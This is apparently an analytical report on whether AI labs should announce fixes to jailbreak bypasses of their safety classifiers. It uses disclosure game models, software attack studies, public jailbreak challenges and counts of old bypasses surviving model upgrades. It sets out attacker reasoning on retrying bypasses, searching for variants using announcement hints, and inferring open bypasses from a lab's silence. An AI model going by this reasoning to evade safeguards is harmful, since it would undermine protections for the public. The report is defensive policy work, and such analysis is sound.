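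When nobody else is willing to publish, the secret attacks could go on for a long time, and a finder may do better by publishing to force a fix. When many others are willing, he may do better by keeping quiet, because one of them will probably force the fix soon and he puts off the mass attack until then. The model can settle at a point in between called a mixed-strategy equilibrium. Each white hat publishes with a probability α, at which both choices carry the same expected loss:

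α = [1/(ε(1 − δ)) − (1 − δ)(B + W)/δ] / W

Here δ measures how much a loss one period from now matters today, where a period is the average time between two discoveries of the same flaw. The factor ε does the same for the delay between publication and attack. If the formula gives zero or less, nobody publishes, and if it gives one or more, everybody does. The size of the loss, C, isn't in the formula because it worsens both choices in the same proportion.

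Nizovtsev and Thursby ran simulations with 2,000 people and δ = 0.99. If attacks follow publication immediately (ε = 1), the formula gives about 80 white hats who would publish. All the white hats in the model are identical, so those who publish are no more reckless than the others and no less concerned about being attacked. Nizovtsev and Thursby therefore conclude that publishing isn't necessarily malicious or irresponsible.

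White hats in the model publish more often when there are more black hats and when flaws are easier to find. The model's formula also implies that releasing more detail makes publishing less attractive, because it lets attackers strike sooner, which raises ε and lowers α. The paper argues instead that more detail should make publishing more attractive.

A vendor that reliably fixes flaws gives white hats less reason to publish. In one variation of the model, the vendor promises a fix within 30 periods. The flaw becomes public before the fix in 26% of cases if the white hats willing to publish make up 1% of the whole population, and in nearly all cases if they make up half. A promise to fix flaws quickly therefore prevents the most mass attacks when few people were going to publish.

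The paper's main policy conclusion is that banning publication would be a mistake. White hats in the model publish only when it reduces their own expected losses, and since they are all alike, whatever is best for one is best for the group. This part of the model fits AI bypasses worst. Someone who publishes a bypass of a biological-weapons safeguard isn't trying to protect his own computer and bears a tiny part of any harm that follows, so his interests can easily differ from the public's.

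Someone who finds a flaw may have other reasons to publish, such as building a reputation. Nizovtsev and Thursby mention a suggestion by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole that security researchers publish to show off their ability, but they looked for a different explanation because finding software flaws seemed to be largely a matter of luck. If so, a discovery is weak evidence of the finder's ability. Finding a universal bypass of a well-defended model takes considerable skill, so reputation is probably a stronger motive for publishing one.

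Nizovtsev and Thursby also let the finder share the flaw with a closed group instead of the public. They assume that the group contains the same proportion of black hats as the population, which is pessimistic for a group of a few AI labs. Under this assumption, sharing helps only if members work on a fix, because otherwise it only informs more attackers. The point about fixes still applies to AI labs. A lab that hears about another company's bypass has to test its own model and change its own safeguards, or the warning only increases the number of people who could leak the bypass.

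### The race between patch and exploit

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are much more optimistic about telling a selected group first, though they study a different decision: how an AI lab should release a new model that is good at both fixing and exploiting software flaws. The lab first chooses how long only defenders will have the new model. A defender and an attacker then race in rounds that each represent a week, with one attempted step per round.

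The defender has to find the flaw and then write, test and ship a patch, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also build an exploit without searching for the flaw, by comparing the patched program with the old one.

An attack in any week causes damage of d × (1 − coverage). Here d is the damage when nobody has the patch, and coverage is the share of users who have installed it. Coverage is zero until the patch ships and then grows at an adoption rate ρ:

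coverage = min(1, ρ × weeks since release)

The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The lab's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week it delays the model's general release.

Each step has some weekly chance of success, and the average number of weeks it takes is one divided by that chance. The paper estimates that an attacker using Claude Mythos Preview has a 31% weekly chance of finding a flaw and a 26% chance of building an exploit, so the two steps take about seven weeks on average. The defender's weekly chances are 31% for finding the flaw, 31% for writing the patch and 37% for testing it. Adding a week to ship the patch brings the defender's average to just over ten weeks, so the attacker usually finishes first.

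If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, his chances fall to 22% and 14%, and he needs nearly twelve weeks. A defender with Mythos Preview will then usually ship the patch before the exploit is ready.

The full game model shows the same pattern. When both sides upgraded from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview together, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22. (A welfare of −1 is roughly the damage from one week's attack on a completely unpatched flaw.) When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker was a generation behind, welfare rose to −9.47 and attack frequency fell to 0.26. Withholding Mythos Preview from both sides didn't help, because this also gave the defender no advantage.

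In the game model, the best head start for the release of Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. Anthropic did give selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release.

The 24-week figure is a rough estimate. It depends on an assumed cost of delay for which Landolt and colleagues had no public data, and when they modeled one flaw instead of two, the best window was 12 weeks. The weekly chances of success are also estimates, from five simulated experts who read benchmark results. All five ran on GPT-5.1, so they may share its mistakes, and the differences between their answers probably understate the real uncertainty. A head start was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied the estimates.

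The more important assumption is that the early-access group keeps its head start, because no attacker joins the group and no other lab releases an equally capable model during the window. Nizovtsev and Thursby reached a much less favourable result for closed groups, partly because their model lets attackers join. For bypasses, this suggests that a lab should choose carefully whom it tells first, and that an early warning is most useful to people who can fix something with it.

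### What changes when everyone gets the fix at once

Landolt and colleagues set ρ at about 0.11 because software companies take an average of about 63 days to repair a known flaw. At that rate, full coverage takes nine weeks. On a hosted model, everyone gets the fix at once, so ρ is 1.

Suppose d = 10 and an attacker exploits the flaw in each of the five weeks after the fix is released. At ρ = 0.2, coverage is 20% in the first week, so the damage is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The damage then falls by 2 each week, for a total of 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 20. At ρ = 1, coverage is complete from the first week and the damage is zero.

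The table adds three cases to these, using the same d and the same five attacks.

| Situation | Damage in weeks 1 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software, ρ = 0.11 | 8.9, 7.8, 6.7, 5.6, 4.5 | 33.5 |
| Faster installation, ρ = 0.2 | 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 20 |
| Hosted model, complete fix, ρ = 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Hosted model, fix prevents 90% of the damage | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Another lab's model with the same flaw, still unfixed | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 |

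These totals are the most damage an announcement could cause over the five weeks. It would cause all of that damage if the attacker learned about the flaw only from the announcement, and none if he already knew.

Within a single lab that has completely fixed a flaw, announcing the fix therefore no longer carries the usual risk. Attackers may learn exactly what the flaw was, but they have nowhere to use it. Landolt and colleagues found a similar effect at values of ρ well below 1. Above a rate of about 0.45, where full coverage takes just over two weeks, the attacker in their model stopped building exploits from patches because too few unpatched users remained.

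Disclosure still causes damage wherever the same flaw remains open. If a second lab needs three weeks to fix its model after reading the announcement, the damage there is 30. Telling that lab privately three weeks before the announcement could reduce this to zero if the lab used the time and nobody leaked the news. A copy of an open-weight model on an attacker's computer never gets the fix, so its coverage stays at zero and the damage continues for as long as the copy is useful to the attacker.

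In this calculation, announcing a complete fix also doesn't make the lab's own users safer, since they are already protected. Any benefit has to come from effects the damage formula leaves out, such as putting pressure on a slow lab or helping other developers find the same weakness.

### Which assumptions fail for AI

All five models assume that a user who has the patch can't be harmed by that flaw. Safeguard fixes are usually less complete. Some attacks got past the best defence that Peng and colleagues tested, even though the attackers weren't adapting to it.

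The 90% row in the table probably makes a partial fix look better than it is, because it spreads the remaining risk evenly, with a tenth of the damage each week. A real attacker may fail many times, find one variation that still works and then use it repeatedly. After that, the damage could return to 10 a week until the lab notices. The number of attempts an attacker can make before the lab bans him may matter more than the percentage the classifier blocks.

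Coverage also only goes up in Landolt and colleagues' formula. But an AI safeguard can get worse after a successful fix. *JailbreaksOverTime* found that a classifier that isn't retrained becomes less effective as attacks change. A lab may also loosen a classifier that refuses too many harmless requests, which could let an old bypass work again. An announcement that was safe when the lab made it could therefore become useful to attackers months later.

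The models have only one vendor or treat each vendor's product separately, though Cavusoglu and colleagues extended this kind of model to several vendors with a common flaw. Treating vendors separately is reasonable when a flaw is a mistake in one company's code. But language models from different labs often share weaknesses because developers train them in similar ways, so a description of one lab's bypass can help someone attack another's model. A lab that relies on a single-vendor model and considers only its own users will conclude that announcing a fix does no harm, and will overlook the damage in the last row of the table.

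In these models, a flaw is also either open or closed, but many bypasses are somewhere in between. A bypass may work on some harmful tasks and fail on others, or succeed so rarely that monitoring catches most people who try it. A better damage formula would let d depend on how much dangerous help the bypass unlocks, and would replace coverage with the share of that harm the fix prevents. Labs have measured parts of this, such as block rates on known attacks, but they know much less about how often a determined attacker would succeed after reading an announcement.

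Each model also covers a single episode, with one flaw or a few at once, so it leaves out how a finder's experience affects what he does with his next discovery. A finder who waited six months for a lab to reply may handle the next one differently. The attacker in these models also has an accurate view of his chances. In Landolt and colleagues' model, players can see each other's progress at every step, whereas someone holding an old bypass may not know whether it still works. If the fix is only partial, whether he keeps trying depends largely on how effective he thinks it is, and an announcement could raise or lower that estimate.

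## Does announcing a fix deter attackers or provoke them?

Announcing a fix may lead attackers to decide that a bypass they already have is no longer worth trying, but it may also help them or others find a new one. Most of the evidence on the size of these effects comes from ordinary software, where attackers who read an announcement can usually still find many unpatched machines.

### The attacker's choice

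Suppose an attacker has a bypass that worked last month and doesn't know whether the lab has fixed it since. The numbers here are invented. A working bypass is worth V = 100 to him, and he thinks this one still works with probability p = 0.5. He values the time, money and risk of losing his account at c = 20 per try. He tries whenever pV is greater than c. Here pV is 0.5 × 100 = 50, so he tries, and his average gain after subtracting c is 30.

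The lab announces that it has fixed this bypass, and the attacker believes it. His estimate falls to p = 0.01. A try is now worth 1 and still costs 20, so he stops.

If the attacker values the effort of a test at only 0.1, the same announcement doesn't stop him. A one-in-a-hundred chance of gaining 100 is worth 1 on average, ten times the effort, so he tests the bypass anyway. Announcing a fix therefore deters attackers only where testing takes a lot of effort. On a service with free accounts, a test may take a minute. A lab can make testing harder by banning accounts that send suspicious requests, but bans don't add much effort if the attacker can open another account straight away. Identity checks make a ban harder to get around.

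Deterrence is also less useful to the lab when the fix is complete, because the attempt it prevents would have failed anyway. The attacker would have wasted 20 on that attempt, and the lab's monitoring might have caught him.

Deterring an attacker prevents harm when the fix is partial. Suppose the fix blocks nine attempts in ten. An attacker who hasn't heard about it still estimates his chance of success at p = 0.5, so he tries, and one time in ten he succeeds. If the lab truthfully tells him the block rate, he lowers his estimate to 0.1. A try is then worth 10, less than it costs, so he gives up. But the same announcement can encourage an attacker whose tries cost 0.1 each, since ten tries would cost him a total of 1.

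### When an announcement helps the search

The attacker could also look for a variant of the old bypass that gets past the fix. Suppose he thinks a variant has a 0.3 probability of working and would cost 40 to find. The search is worth 30 on average, so he doesn't bother. If the lab then mentions in its announcement which kind of weakness it repaired, the hint cuts the cost of the search to 25, and he searches.

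The table combines the two decisions under the assumptions that the old bypass has a 1% chance of working after the fix and that each try costs 20.

| What the lab publishes | What the attacker does | Chance that he gets a working bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tries the old bypass once | 1% |
| A bare announcement of the fix | Gives up | 0% |
| An announcement with a useful hint | Drops the old bypass and searches for a variant | 30% |

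The bare announcement does best, but it beats silence by only one percentage point, and the hint does far worse. The figures come from invented inputs, but the reason for the difference is general. An announcement deters attackers from using a technique the lab has already mostly blocked, while a hint can lead them to techniques the lab may not have blocked at all.

The more detail an announcement gives, the more it helps an attacker search for a bypass. He learns almost nothing from a statement that the lab fixed "a bypass", because he already assumes that bypasses exist. A general description of the weakness narrows his search. Full technical detail may save him most of the work, and it also reaches people who would never have started from scratch.

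The lab can reduce this risk by blocking variants before it publishes. If further work lowers the variant's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.2, the search is worth 20 but costs 25 even with the hint. Generating imitation attacks from a single example, as Peng and colleagues did, could therefore improve the fix and make a later announcement safer.

A hint also matters less if searching is already cheap. An attacker who can find the variant for 15 without help will look for it whatever the lab publishes. Better AI tools for finding bypasses would let more attackers do this, so the lab would gain less by withholding a general description.

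### What attackers can learn from silence

If a lab announces some of its fixes, attackers can infer that a bypass it hasn't mentioned is more likely to still work. Suppose an attacker knows that the lab has completely fixed half of the bypasses in circulation. If the lab never announces fixes, he gives each bypass a 50% chance of still working. If it announces every fix, he knows that the bypasses it hasn't mentioned still work. If it announces a random half of its fixes, then out of every four bypasses, one is fixed and announced, one is fixed but unannounced, and two still work. A bypass the lab hasn't mentioned therefore has a two in three chance of working.

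This can make an announcement policy backfire when c, the cost of each attempt, is high. At c = 60, an attacker facing a silent lab tries nothing, because a 50% chance of gaining 100 is worth only 50. If the lab announces half of its fixes, every unannounced bypass becomes worth trying. At c = 20, the attacker would have tried every bypass anyway, and the announcements spare him failed attempts that might have led to a ban.

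The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, explained why silence tends to look like bad news. In their argument, each seller knows the quality of their product and can prove it. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, every seller with a better product has a reason to disclose its quality. The average quality among silent sellers then falls, so the best of them disclose too. This continues until buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

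Something similar could happen to a lab after someone posts a bypass on social media. People will assume the lab knows about it. If the lab usually announces its fixes but says nothing this time, they will suspect that the bypass still works.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails when outsiders can't tell whether a company has any information to disclose. A silent company might just not know anything, so companies with bad news can stay silent without revealing that they have it. If a bypass circulates in a small private group, the lab may never have heard of it, so outsiders can't conclude from its silence that it is neglecting a known problem.

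But this ambiguity protects the lab's reputation better than it protects the safeguard. An attacker in that private group mainly wants to know whether the bypass works, and a bypass the lab doesn't know about is probably open too. He can't be certain, because a lab sometimes closes a bypass by accident when it retrains a classifier or replaces the model.

A lab can also reveal less by announcing its fixes in batches. If it does so every three months, attackers can infer very little from its silence about a bypass from last week. OpenAI's statement that bypasses from earlier testing "remain covered" has a similar effect, because it doesn't identify any of them.

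### Models of secrecy and deception

Zhuang and Bier (2011), in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, modelled a defender of physical targets who moves first and can tell the attacker the truth about her defences, mislead him or say nothing. Their work suggests that she should always prefer the truth if she has no private information and telling it costs no more than the alternatives. Secrecy or deception can be better if the attacker doesn't know something important about her, such as how effective her defences are.

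*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) extended this to repeated encounters. In one example, the game lasts two rounds and the target is worth 20 to the attacker, who thinks there is a 90% chance that the defender is weak. An attack succeeds one time in three against a weak defender's short-term defences, which makes it worth about 6.7, and one time in five against a strong defender's, which makes it worth 4. In each round, the defender loses nothing by telling the truth about her defences, 1 by keeping them secret and 2 by lying about them.

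The results depend on the cost of an attack. At a cost of 2, the attacker attacks whatever he hears, and at 8 he never attacks, so in both cases strong and weak defenders tell the truth rather than pay for secrecy. At a cost of 4, he would leave a strong defender alone if he could recognise her. She pays for secrecy in the first round to show that she is strong, since a weak defender wouldn't find this worthwhile, and the attacker doesn't attack in the second round. At a cost of 6, the weak defender imitates the strong one's secrecy a third of the time, and the attacker attacks a secretive defender 85% of the time.

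Secrecy signals strength in this example because only a strong defender is willing to make the sacrifice it requires. That doesn't carry over well to AI labs, because staying silent about a fix is the easiest thing a lab can do, even if its safeguards are weak. The result for the lowest attack cost does carry over. An announcement didn't stop the attacker whose cost per try was 0.1, and when the attack cost is low enough, nothing the defender says changes what the attacker does.

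Zhuang and colleagues also found cases where a defender benefits from lying. In one, a defender who finds the more deterrent kind of protection expensive buys the cheaper kind and claims to have bought the other. This can deter an attack when attacks are fairly costly. The lie works only once if the attacker sees the previous round's defences, but it can work in both rounds if he never sees them. These numerical examples show what can happen, but the researchers didn't fit them to real attacks.

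The equivalent lie for a lab would be to announce a fix it hadn't made. An attacker who could easily test the bypass would soon find out. Customers and other researchers, who aren't in the model, might believe it for much longer.

The legal scholar Peter Swire argues in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many third-party users, when there is no way to warn only friendly defenders, and when no central authority can ensure that defences are installed. A hosted model has many users, but the lab installs the defences itself and can contact other labs privately. By this test, publishing a fix helps defend a hosted model less than it helps defend ordinary software.

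Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001) also distinguishes first-time attacks from repeated ones. A hidden defence surprises an attacker only until he runs into it. Someone who can query a model thousands of times will soon discover which requests fail, so keeping a fix secret doesn't achieve much for long.

### Patches that pretend to fail

A defender can also try to stop attackers from learning whether a flaw is fixed by testing it. Araujo, Hamlen and colleagues proposed this for web servers in *From Patches to Honey-Patches* (2014). An ordinary patch makes the exploit fail, which shows the attacker that the flaw is closed. A honey-patch also closes the flaw, but when it detects an exploit attempt, it quietly moves the attacker to an isolated decoy that still looks vulnerable and contains false data. The attacker thinks he has broken in, and the defender can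 watch what he does next.

An AI lab could copy the idea by giving a plausible but useless answer whenever a classifier recognises an old bypass. This would change the attacker's calculation even if accounts were free, because he would have to check whether the answer was correct. For instructions on making a weapon, that might take laboratory work far more expensive than sending a message.

The trick would be hard to use responsibly. Classifiers sometimes flag harmless requests, so a student might get false chemistry information without knowing it, and false instructions can themselves be dangerous. The protests over Fable 5's quietly worsened answers suggest that users would object too.

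A honey-patch also conflicts with announcing the fix, since the deception fails if the attacker knows the bypass no longer works. But a lab could disclose that it uses decoy answers without saying where. Attackers would then have reason to doubt the answers from bypasses that worked.

### Attacks on software after disclosure

Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to measure how attackers respond to disclosure. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers. Because honeypots have no legitimate users, attacks on them are much easier to identify than attacks on real machines. The researchers recorded the traffic reaching the honeypots during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They then counted attempts to exploit 328 randomly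 selected software flaws, some of which became public or received a patch during the study.

Their results vary a lot with the method.

| Method | Effect of publishing a secret flaw | Effect of patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing average changes from one period to the next | 0.74 more attacks per day | 0.48 fewer |
| Regression comparing each flaw with itself | 0.11 more | 0.17 more |
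| Regression that also allows for time since publication and patch | A jump, then a gradual decline | About 31 fewer |

The two regressions give opposite results on whether patching a known flaw increases or reduces attacks. The figure of 31 is also hard to reconcile with the raw data, in which secret, published and patched flaws each averaged fewer than one attack per day.

The top row seems to contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 per day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the calculation counts this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, publishing adds about 0.25 attacks per day and patching a published flaw makes almost no difference.

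Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few busy weeks can change the averages considerably. Arora and colleagues also warn that honeypots probably record too many trivial attacks and too few sophisticated ones. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much disclosure increases attacks, though all three methods showed some increase.

Arora and colleagues also found that the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication for flaws without a patch and 16 days for flaws with one. They think attackers learned how to exploit the flaws from the patches themselves. If so, much of the provocation came from the changed code, which an attacker can't see when a lab fixes a hosted model.

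Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham used far more data in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). They compared flaws that finders immediately disclosed in full with flaws that went through limited disclosure, in which the vendor or security companies hear first. On the LSE Business Review blog, they describe a log of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Siddharth Bhattacharya's summary of the paper.

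Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms. It also raised the risk of a first attack on any given day after the report. The total number of attacks was about the same under both policies, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that disclosure led defenders to protect themselves earlier, and that attackers then moved on to other flaws. The harmful effect was larger in periods when many flaws became public at once, perhaps because attackers took advantage of overworked security teams.

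The unchanged total is encouraging for software, but it's less relevant to a hosted model, because full disclosure helped in this study by getting firms to act sooner. The faster spread of attacks would still matter for other labs with the same weakness. Finders also chose how to disclose each flaw, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the statistical analysis didn't fully account for.

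In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products to look for attacks that began before the flaw they exploited was disclosed. They checked whether malicious files that Symantec had linked to known flaws had appeared on any customer's computer before the disclosure date. They found 18 zero-days, including 11 that nobody had previously known were attacked before disclosure.

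Attackers had been using these flaws in secret for an average of 312 days, usually against few targets. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

That figure is the largest increase for any of the 18 flaws. It is based on counts of distinct malicious files, and criminals can produce many of these by repackaging one attack. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase, and think it more likely that other criminals added the proven attacks to their own malware. Attackers were already exploiting all 18 flaws, so the study can't show what happens when someone discloses a flaw that no attacker has found.

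Even so, the pattern is plausible. Before disclosure, a few skilled attackers use a flaw sparingly because they don't want to lose it. Afterwards anyone can use it, and attackers can expect to find victims because many machines remain exposed despite the fix. *Navigating Software Vulnerabilities*, which followed more than 150,000 medium and large US organisations from 2000 to 2018, found that 57% used server software with severe flaws even when secure versions were available.

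Before-and-after comparisons are also unreliable because attackers may become active before the announcement. *The Internet Changes Before the Advisory Drops*, a report by GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, covers 103 days of traffic aimed at products from 18 network equipment makers. GreyNoise detected 104 surges, and 68 of them came before the disclosure of a flaw in the same maker's products, with a median gap of 11 days. As Cybersecurity Dive notes, GreyNoise sells this kind of early warning. Matching surges to disclosures by maker is also loose, because large makers disclose flaws often. If the pattern is real, though, some of the attacks that follow an announcement were already coming before it was made.

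### How attackers adapt to a policy

All these studies describe attackers responding to the disclosure practices of their time. If those practices change, attackers may behave differently. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for organisations that can't patch everything and have to decide what to patch first.

People usually compare patching rules by replaying past attacks to see which rule would have prevented more damage. This assumes that attackers would have done the same things under either rule. Jiang and colleagues simulated a game, with eight flaws and eight periods, in which the attacker sees the rule before choosing which exploits to develop. The rule is either evidence-first, which starts with flaws that attackers are known to be using, or score-first, which starts with flaws that have the highest published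 danger scores.

When exploits were moderately expensive to develop, the two evaluation methods favoured different rules. In a replay of past attacks, evidence-first was better by 3.0% of the losses under existing practice. When the attacker could respond, score-first was better by 4.7%. The attacker developed an average of 3.68 exploits under evidence-first and 3.19 under score-first, because evidence-first left some dangerous flaws exposed for longer. At the low and high development costs chosen for comparison, both methods favoured the same rule.

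The ranking also depended on the attacker's beliefs. In a version where every organisation had adopted the new rule, the ranking changed once the attacker believed that about 43% had.

The payoffs in this game are invented, and it models the order of patching, not announcements. It still shows why a lab should be careful about what it infers from its own records. Suppose a lab that has always patched silently finds that attackers retry old bypasses for months. It can't conclude that they would stop if it announced its fixes. They might instead learn to search the announcements for hints and to assume that any bypass the lab hasn't mentioned still works.

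### Public challenges and old bypasses

Public challenges provide the clearest evidence of what happens when an AI lab draws attention to its safeguards. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a demonstration of its first classifiers. People sent more than 300,000 messages, and four participants got through all eight levels.

A prize and a public challenge can provoke many attacks. But most of these attackers wanted the money or the credit and were willing to tell Anthropic what they had found, so their behavior is a poor guide to how criminals would react to a brief announcement of a fix.

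The challenges are more useful as evidence of how much effort it takes to find a bypass. The later bounty on Fable 5 produced one narrow bypass for roughly every 50,000 attempts. At the invented price of 0.1 per try, an attacker would spend 5,000 on average to find something worth 100 to him. The comparison is rough because a skilled attacker's tries are much better than the average contestant's. Still, it suggests that testing an old bypass can take very little effort, while finding a new one for a well-defended model takes a great deal. If so, announcing a fix won't deter much testing, and a good hint could save an attacker a lot of work.

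Tests of old bypasses on new models show what an attacker might expect if the lab says nothing. 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI systems, tests every known bypass in its catalogue against each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, found that 130 of these bypasses worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor, Opus 4.8, and at least 11 on Fable 5.

The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, and 0DIN sells a scanning tool based on it.

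If every bypass that worked on one model had also worked on the model before it, about 70% survived the first upgrade and at least 12% survived the second. An attacker with V = 100 and c = 20 needs a 20% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. He would have retried his old bypass on Opus 4.8, but might not have on Fable 5, even with no announcement. A lab that reliably closes old bypasses can therefore build a reputation that deters some attackers without publishing a list of its fixes. Outside testers such as 0DIN help build that reputation when they publish their counts.

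Attackers can't safely assume that their old bypasses will fail on a more capable model. In a competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, people attacked many models. More capable models were slightly harder to break, but capability explained only about 10% of the variation (R² = 0.097). Davies, who presented the results, attributes the large improvements to deliberate investment in safeguards. Announcing that investment would therefore give attackers information they couldn't infer from the model's general ability.

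Over two years of testing, Davies's team also developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders made progress. His team is paid to keep going, whereas an ordinary criminal might give up or choose an easier target. But the failure of an old bypass may be enough to make a determined attacker look for a new one, whether or not the lab has announced a fix.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare what attackers do after announced and silent fixes to AI models. Hall's counts don't separate the two, and every challenge tested a safeguard that its owner had publicised.

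The strongest indirect evidence is that disclosure can provoke attackers. Several software studies, using different data, found that attacks come sooner or spread further when people learn about a flaw that many machines still have. This supports keeping the details of a bypass private while other models remain vulnerable to it. The studies provide little evidence about the effect of a bare announcement of a complete fix, because it gives attackers no code to study and there are no unpatched users to attack.

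Almost no direct evidence shows that announcements deter attackers. The argument for deterrence holds only if the attacker believes the lab and finds it hard to test the bypass. Labs' bans and identity checks probably discourage him more than the announcement does, because without them he could simply test the bypass himself.

A lab could run the missing experiment on whether announcements deter attackers, using records it already keeps. It might fix forty bypasses over a year, announce a randomly chosen twenty in equally vague terms, and count how often people retried each old bypass or tried a close variant. Forty is a small sample, and one determined group could distort the results. Attackers who noticed the policy would also start to draw conclusions from the lab's silence about the other twenty. And because the lab would see only activity on its own service, attackers who moved to another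 company's model would appear to have been deterred.

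## How does a lab's secrecy change what finders do?

A lab can keep a bypass secret only if the person who found it does too. Finders who expect nothing in return for their silence may stop reporting to the lab and publish their discoveries instead, so attackers would learn about each bypass as soon as the lab does.

### A single report

A small game with invented payoffs illustrates the problem. A finder discovers a bypass and can publish it at once or report it privately to the lab. If he reports it, the lab can treat him fairly by fixing the flaw, crediting him and letting him publish later. It can instead suppress the report by patching silently, giving him no credit and indefinitely forbidding him to discuss it.

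| What happens | Finder gets | Lab gets |
|---|---|---|
| The finder publishes at once | 1 | 0 |
| He reports privately and the lab deals fairly | 3 | 3 |
| He reports privately and the lab suppresses | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the lab and the finder deal with each other only once. After the lab receives a report, it gets 5 from suppressing it and 3 from treating the finder fairly, so it suppresses the report. The finder can predict this. He would get 0 from reporting and 1 from publishing, so he publishes and the lab gets 0. Both would have preferred that he report and the lab treat him fairly.

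The finder doesn't need to be sure of fair treatment, though. If he thinks the probability of fair treatment is q, reporting is worth 3q to him on average, which is more than publishing is worth whenever q is above one third. A lab with a mediocre reputation might therefore still receive reports.

### Why a lab might keep its word

Labs receive more than one report. Suppose that in each period a new finder discovers a new bypass and knows how the lab treated earlier finders. Finders report privately until the lab suppresses a report, and after that they publish immediately. The threat to publish is credible because publishing is each finder's best option once finders expect suppression.

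The lab's discount factor, δ, measures how much a benefit from the next report is worth to it today. At δ = 0.9, a benefit of 10 next time is worth 9 now. The factor is lower if the lab is short-sighted or doubts there will be a next report.

A lab that always deals fairly earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). If it suppresses the first report, it earns 5 and then nothing. Fair dealing is therefore at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 0.4.

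This works so well only if finders keep publishing bypasses instead of reporting them. If they go back to reporting after publishing just one, the lab compares 5 with 3 + 3δ, and δ has to be at least 0.67. A boycott lasting two bypasses lowers the requirement to about 0.46, close to the figure for a permanent boycott.

### When nobody notices a breach

Finders can't punish a breach they never hear about. A finder whose report the lab suppressed may know that something went wrong, but the gag stops him from warning the next finder. Let m be the probability that finders in general learn of a breach.

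A lab that suppresses every report earns 5 on the first. It earns another 5 on the second only if nobody noticed the first breach, which has probability 1 − m, and so on. Its expected total is 5 + 5δ(1 − m) + 5δ²(1 − m)² + …, or 5/(1 − δ(1 − m)). Fair dealing is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ(1 − m)).

Multiplying out gives 3 − 3δ + 3δm ≥ 5 − 5δ, and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ 2/(2 + 3m).

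A lab that thinks of cheating only once and then behaving well faces the same condition.

| Chance that finders learn of a breach (m) | Lowest δ at which fair dealing holds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.87 |

Silent patching lowers m. If a lab normally announces its fixes, a finder whose bypass stops working without an announcement has reason to suspect that the lab used his report without acknowledging it. If the lab never announces fixes, he can't tell whether it used his report, acted on somebody else's, or closed the flaw by accident while retraining a classifier. Other finders don't know that there was a report.

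Silence also makes an honest lab look dishonest. Bounty programmes often pay only the first person to report a flaw, as Anthropic does for flaws in its software. The second finder sees the flaw disappear and gets nothing, which looks a lot like suppression. Let f be the chance that finders wrongly conclude, after a fairly treated report, that the lab cheated. The condition then becomes

δ ≥ 2/(2 + 3m − 5f).

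With m at 0.25, a false alarm rate of 5% raises the required δ from 0.73 to 0.8. At 15%, the required δ reaches 1, and no lab is patient enough to meet it, because finders would abandon an honest lab so soon that honesty would no longer be worthwhile.

Fair dealing is much easier to sustain when a lab gets reports every week. At δ = 0.95 and with no false alarms, it holds as long as finders learn of at least about 3.5% of breaches. A universal bypass of a well-defended model is more worrying. Such bypasses are rare, so the lab may not expect another report of comparable value for a long time, and it could gain a lot by burying this one.

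In this game, a lab can patch a flaw silently without committing a breach, for example if it waits a few months, then credits the finder and lets him publish. It can also raise m without revealing a technique, for example by publishing the dates it received and closed each report. Permanent silence is the problem, because outsiders can't distinguish it from suppression.

The game may help explain why private reporting has worked fairly well between labs and government testers. UK AISI tests one model after another, so it expects to deal with the same labs again, and it has the skill to check whether a flaw it reported is still open. Independent finders often have neither advantage.

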